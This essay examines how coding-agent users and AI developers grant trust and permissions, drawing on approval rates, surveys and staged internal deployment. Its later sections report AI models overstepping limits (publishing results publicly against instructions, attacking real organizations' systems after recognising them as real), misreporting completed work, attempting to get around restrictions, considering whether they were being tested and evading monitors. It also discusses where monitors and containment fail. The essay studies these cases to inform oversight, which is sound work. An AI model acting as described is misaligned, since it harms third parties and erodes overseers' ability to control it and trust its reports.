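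Among customers, however, interruptions became more common with experience. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave more emphasis to how small the increase was.

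Longer turns might account for all of the increase in interruptions per turn. In Anthropic's later study, each request set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve when the user seemed to be an expert. Interrupting 5 per cent of five-action turns works out to one interruption per 100 actions, compared with 0.75 for interrupting 9 per cent of twelve-action turns. This comparison is rough, because expertise at a task isn't the same as time on an account, but it shows that a higher rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer attention.

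Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. According to Anthropic, users gave missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of them. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14 per cent the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. Even a well-timed interruption usually comes after the agent has started to act, when the user can still undo a bad edit but may not be able to recover a deleted database.

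The same figures could also mean that trust starts fairly high. Newer users had to change a setting to get full auto-approve, and they still used it in a fifth of their sessions. Even if they saw approval prompts in the other sessions, they may not have read them.

### How closely people read approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to a passing remark in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Salerno, Gao and colleagues, whose survey appears below, are among those who cite the figure. Anthropic's article doesn't give the period, the number of prompts or the number of users, and it doesn't separate new users from experienced ones. The figure covers only manual prompts, so it leaves out any actions that users had already allowed to run without asking.

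Anthropic gave a higher figure, 97 per cent, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

An approval rate can't show how carefully people read requests. If 3 requests in 100 should be refused, someone who reads them all and judges each one correctly will approve 97 per cent, and so will someone who refuses 3 at random.

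Users are much more critical of the plans an agent sets out before acting, and reject 39 per cent of them. They can judge a plan by what they want, without needing to know what a particular command would do. They may also reject a plan just to ask for changes.

Anthropic also reported a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

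Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Fatigue can't explain why 83 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command early on. Some may have trusted the agent from the start, and others may not have recognized the danger. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so some may not have cared. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

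Two independent surveys also found that many users check lightly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Anyone who saw only their settings and clicks could easily mistake this decline in attention for growing trust.

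Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. For at least one kind, 64 per cent did so often. The share was similar whether developers carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 per cent) or not (67 per cent). This matters because some harmful actions leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent could read a file of passwords while writing a working login page.

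Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is evidence against the idea that people skip checks only because nobody has warned them, though it doesn't show that awareness makes them careless.

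Neither survey is good evidence about beginners. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had used agents for a year or more, and only 5 per cent of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed had used them for less than six months.

### Other explanations for the rise

Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code's default settings may explain part of the change. A newcomer who trusts Claude Code completely may approve actions by hand for weeks because he hasn't found the setting that turns off the prompts. In that case, the 20 per cent understates early trust, and some of the later rise comes from people learning how the product works.

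Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans have run in auto mode unless someone had already chosen another default. A new user who keeps the default now leaves most approvals to the classifier, while one who kept it a year earlier approved each action by hand. Comparing the two groups' settings would therefore show very little about whether people's trust had changed.

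People may also turn prompts off for convenience. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Under the calculative rule p > L/(G + L), convenience can change behaviour while trust stays the same. Suppose a user is 70 per cent sure that the agent will do a task safely, and she would lose 4 if it made a mistake. If skipping the prompts gains her 1, she needs to be more than 80 per cent sure, so she should keep them. If she starts giving the agent longer tasks, and skipping the prompts now gains her 4, she only needs to be more than 50 per cent sure, so she should turn them off.

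The amount at risk matters too. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone who tries Claude Code in an empty folder on a spare computer has almost nothing to lose, so auto-approval there requires hardly any trust. Anthropic's figures for newer and experienced users don't show what the agent could have damaged.

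Low stakes probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. A general habit of approving actions may carry over to work where it is more dangerous.

Someone who opens a new account may already have used other coding agents. In the same survey, 91 per cent of developers used at least two. Someone who has used a rival product for a year may turn on auto-approve in their first hour with Claude Code, based on how similar agents have behaved (categorization, in the 1998 model). About 57 per cent of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or vendor from experience or reputation. The question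 combined experience with reputation, so the result doesn't show how much of that trust came from experience.

Cautious users may also leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 20 always use auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit because the prompts annoy them, 20 of the remaining 50 users are auto-approvers, so the rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing how they work. Cautious users who stay but use the product less could have a similar effect, because they would never reach 750 sessions in five months.

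Lasting differences between people make this explanation more plausible. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation, and differences between activities accounted for 2.1 per cent. Because developers differ this much, the average can shift a lot when the product's users change.

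An imbalance in departures large enough to explain the whole rise seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of it. Anthropic could check by following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th. That would show how much individual users change, but not whether the change comes from trust, convenience, or learning about the settings.

### Trust a new model may inherit

Claude Code users keep the same account when a new release changes the model. Anthropic measured the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

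The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch if the rise had depended only on what the models could do. Anthropic suggested that frequent users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements had all contributed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users had doubled or because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

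Users may give a new model the freedom its predecessor earned, though this is an inference that goes beyond Anthropic's claims. When an account manager leaves, the replacement often gets the same clients and database login on the first day. Similarly, a user who has let one model work alone for 40 minutes may let the next one do so without first testing it on shorter tasks. Saved permissions could have the same effect even if the user never thinks about it. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Because these rules name commands rather than models, they can still apply after the user switches models.

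The trust users carry over from an old model to a new one may be justified if the two behave alike, even though the new model hasn't earned it. But a more capable model may attempt things the old one never tried. If the old model never found a password left in a settings file, its clean record is no evidence of what the new model would do with one.

The evidence that a new model inherits users' trust in the previous one is weak. Anthropic's chart showed a seven-day average, and people may switch to a new model on different days, so abrupt changes in individual behavior could look gradual in the average. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company with its own commercial interest in the subject, separated turns by model. Under Claude Opus 4.6, the longest turns lasted a fairly steady 70 to 100 minutes. Under its successor, Opus 4.7, they started shorter, rose above 150 minutes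 and settled near 90.

Jellyfish Research took this to mean that users explore each new model and gradually learn to trust it, which would suggest that their trust in earlier models doesn't fully carry over. But turns could also be shorter at first because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Turn length is a poor measure of trust anyway, since Jellyfish Research found that some agents spent much of a long turn waiting for automated tests to finish.

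A better test would compare each user's auto-approvals, refusals and interruptions in their last 20 sessions with the old model and their first 20 with the new one, on similar tasks. If users build trust from scratch with each model, auto-approval should fall after the switch and then recover. If they carry their trust over, auto-approval should stay level, and they should give the new model more freedom than first-time users of Claude Code do.

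Users may also give a new model the same freedom out of inertia, because saved settings remain in force until somebody changes them. To separate inertia from trust, Anthropic could randomly choose half of the users who switch models and ask them to set their permissions again. If they mostly restore their old settings, they are choosing to give the new model the same freedom. If many choose stricter settings, some of the freedom that the other half gives the new model comes from settings they haven't reconsidered.

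## How developers set a new model's first permissions

A developer's employees usually use a new model in their own work before customers get it, so someone has to decide what the model may do for them at first. The employees know much more about the model than a new customer does, but nobody has yet seen it do a real job.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave it to staff for "limited, monitored internal use", apparently relying on its usual pre-deployment evaluations as well as the limits and monitoring. It didn't publish how many employees had access or what the limits were.

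The evaluations had missed a problem caused by the model's persistence. Earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post its results only on the company's chat system but published them on a public website. In another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions by taking steps that could each look acceptable alone. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access.

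According to OpenAI, earlier models had not found a way around the restriction on publishing and had given up. They stayed within it at least partly because they lacked the ability or persistence to get around it, so their clean record was poor evidence of what a more capable successor would do.

OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also gave users a better view of the model's actions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. After a pause, the user decides whether the model may continue. This safeguard therefore depends partly on people reading alerts more carefully than many users of coding agents read approval prompts.

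OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

The replay is better evidence about known kinds of failure than about new ones, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents. No failures have been recorded in the few weeks since then, but without the number of sessions, nobody outside the company can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

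### Few users, long tasks

OpenAI used a form of graduated privilege from the start, beginning with limited use and planning to expand only after learning from that use. After the incidents, it withdrew access completely, then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

Limiting who can use a model doesn't limit how much damage it can do in one session. OpenAI describes no earlier stage in which this model did only short or trivial tasks. Similarly, a firm might give a new account manager only one client, but make it the firm's largest and leave the manager unsupervised for a month. Blau's advice to start with small favours applies to the size of each favour as well as the number.

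In a single session, the model published results to a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The consequences were mild, but OpenAI could not reverse them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models also acted on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies, with minimal impact in the cases found so far.

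OpenAI made its steps more formal after some of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added evaluations of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) that can block a model's internal use. These are followed by a period of restricted use before more staff can use the model as a coding agent. The company also monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

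By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. The review considers the model and its safeguards together, so a model could gain access because monitoring had improved, even if its conduct had not.

### A test environment with an open connection

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

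The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had left the machines connected. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed the runs, although the earliest incident dated from April.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the models "broke out" of the environment. Anthropic says that they used an open path and never deliberately tried to escape. If the models broke out, Anthropic overestimated either their good conduct or the strength of the barrier, whereas if the path was open, it was wrong to think there was a barrier at all. Anthropic has an interest in its own account, which makes its models look better, but that account is specific and also reflects badly on the company.

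If Anthropic is right, the misplaced trust was mainly institution-based, because it was trust in the containment around the models. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse of released models so that it could measure what the models could do. It acknowledged that this is safe only with proper containment. The 1998 model lists belief in such protective arrangements as a source of trust and calls it structural assurance. If the containment had worked, Anthropic would have needed to trust the models very little.

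Because the assurance was false, Anthropic took a risk on the models' conduct without deciding to. Much of that risk fell on the three organizations, which hadn't agreed to it. Each of the two companies may have assumed the other had checked the connection. Anthropic listed several precautions that could have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs.

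Reading a sample of the transcripts would have been a slow way to find the problem. There were 6 such runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one, and reviewers would need to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much quicker.

The outcome also depended on what the models did once they had reached real systems. According to its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as real in all four of its runs, but it continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped after finding evidence that its target was real, although it had already broken into one company's application. Anthropic was cautious about treating these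 differences as progress because they came from three separate incidents, not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model), but added that the two kinds of failure have no sharp boundary. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. So Anthropic seems to have treated the incidents as some evidence about its models as well as about its containment.

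### Checks before the first internal use

Developers have not always finished testing a model before their own staff use it widely. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, one developer said outside experts had completed certain safety tests before broad internal deployment, while another said it had completed its external tests only afterwards.

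Anthropic used to give staff access to an early version of a model as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a new 24-hour block on wider use. During that time, only a small testing group could use the model, and nobody could use it in internal tools such as Claude Code. Specialists ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

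The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, though they found that the model sometimes misrepresented its own work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not. They missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic saw only during later monitored use.

Anthropic gave several reasons for this. Its automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, a one-day check drew attention to blatant failures, and many of the worst behaviours were rare. For example, later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses. At a rate of exactly 0.01 per cent, testers would need about 30,000 independent responses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such attempt.

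Restricting the test to a few people also reduced the variety of tasks, so the narrower the first access, the less a developer can learn from it. Anthropic still considered the check worthwhile and planned to repeat it with future models.

OpenAI defends limited early use on similar grounds, arguing that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do, so a developer has to watch the model in real work and be ready to stop it. OpenAI's own case and the Mythos Preview case both support this. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman made a similar point about employees judging a new manager. But the argument justifies only as much early access as a developer needs to learn from, and it is strongest where the developer can reverse any harm.

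### Evidence about the model and evidence about its predecessors

Tests before first use give a model a record of its own, much as a work sample does for a job applicant. If staff trust the model because of those tests, their trust is at least partly earned, even though the model has done no real work for them.

OpenAI had evidence of this kind for Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports another set of tests, in which the models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

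These results come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, so fewer flags don't necessarily mean proportionally less misbehaviour. OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

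Developers also draw on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that if the company's previous models had had dangerous hidden goals, heavy use, sometimes in high-stakes situations, would probably have produced warning signs. It concludes that the same development process should be unlikely to produce such goals in Mythos Preview. This reasoning resembles categorization in the 1998 model.

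Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from its previous model to Mythos Preview was larger than in earlier releases. OpenAI's long-running model shows why giving it less weight is sensible.

Even so, experience with predecessors matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it as one of four grounds for thinking that its models don't have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on this experience alone, and also based on its assessment of the models themselves. Two arguments about training each make it "somewhat unlikely", and overall Anthropic considers it "very unlikely". The grounds support each other best if they can't all fail for the same reason, but a model that hid its faults whenever it might be under observation could undermine several of them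 at once.

Developers can also carry a judgement forward from one release to the next. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that it still assessed overall alignment risk as low, as set out in the August report. It also tested Opus 5.5 directly, so the card combines new evidence with an older argument.

People outside these companies have to rely more on the developer's reputation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings could give outsiders a firmer basis for trust, though still a different one from experience of a particular model at work.

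### Why permissions don't reveal attitudes

These decisions don't show how much the people who made them trusted the model. A team might let a model work overnight because they think it is safe, because it is very useful, because a competitor is ahead, or because they can easily undo any damage. Neither company measured how much each reason mattered.

The reasons developers give are mostly judgements about benefit and risk. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of Mythos Preview, especially for cyber defence, justified risks that seemed manageable. It considered the model its best-aligned yet but also slightly riskier than earlier ones, because it was more capable and worked more independently. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but each incident does four times as much damage, the expected harm doubles, even though people have good reason to think better of the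 model's conduct.

Developers may also restrict a model tightly for reasons other than distrust. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date but put it under stricter controls than earlier models, because its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws made any misconduct more dangerous. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. This suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, though it may still affect how long a delay lasts or how much access staff get.

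There may not yet be any study of how much professional overseers trust a model before they first use it. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members for its February 2026 risk report, but METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, notes that the company used the results to judge the model's capabilities. Those answers are at most evidence of trust in the model's ability. An engineer who considers a model extremely capable may be less willing to leave it alone with the company's systems for that reason.
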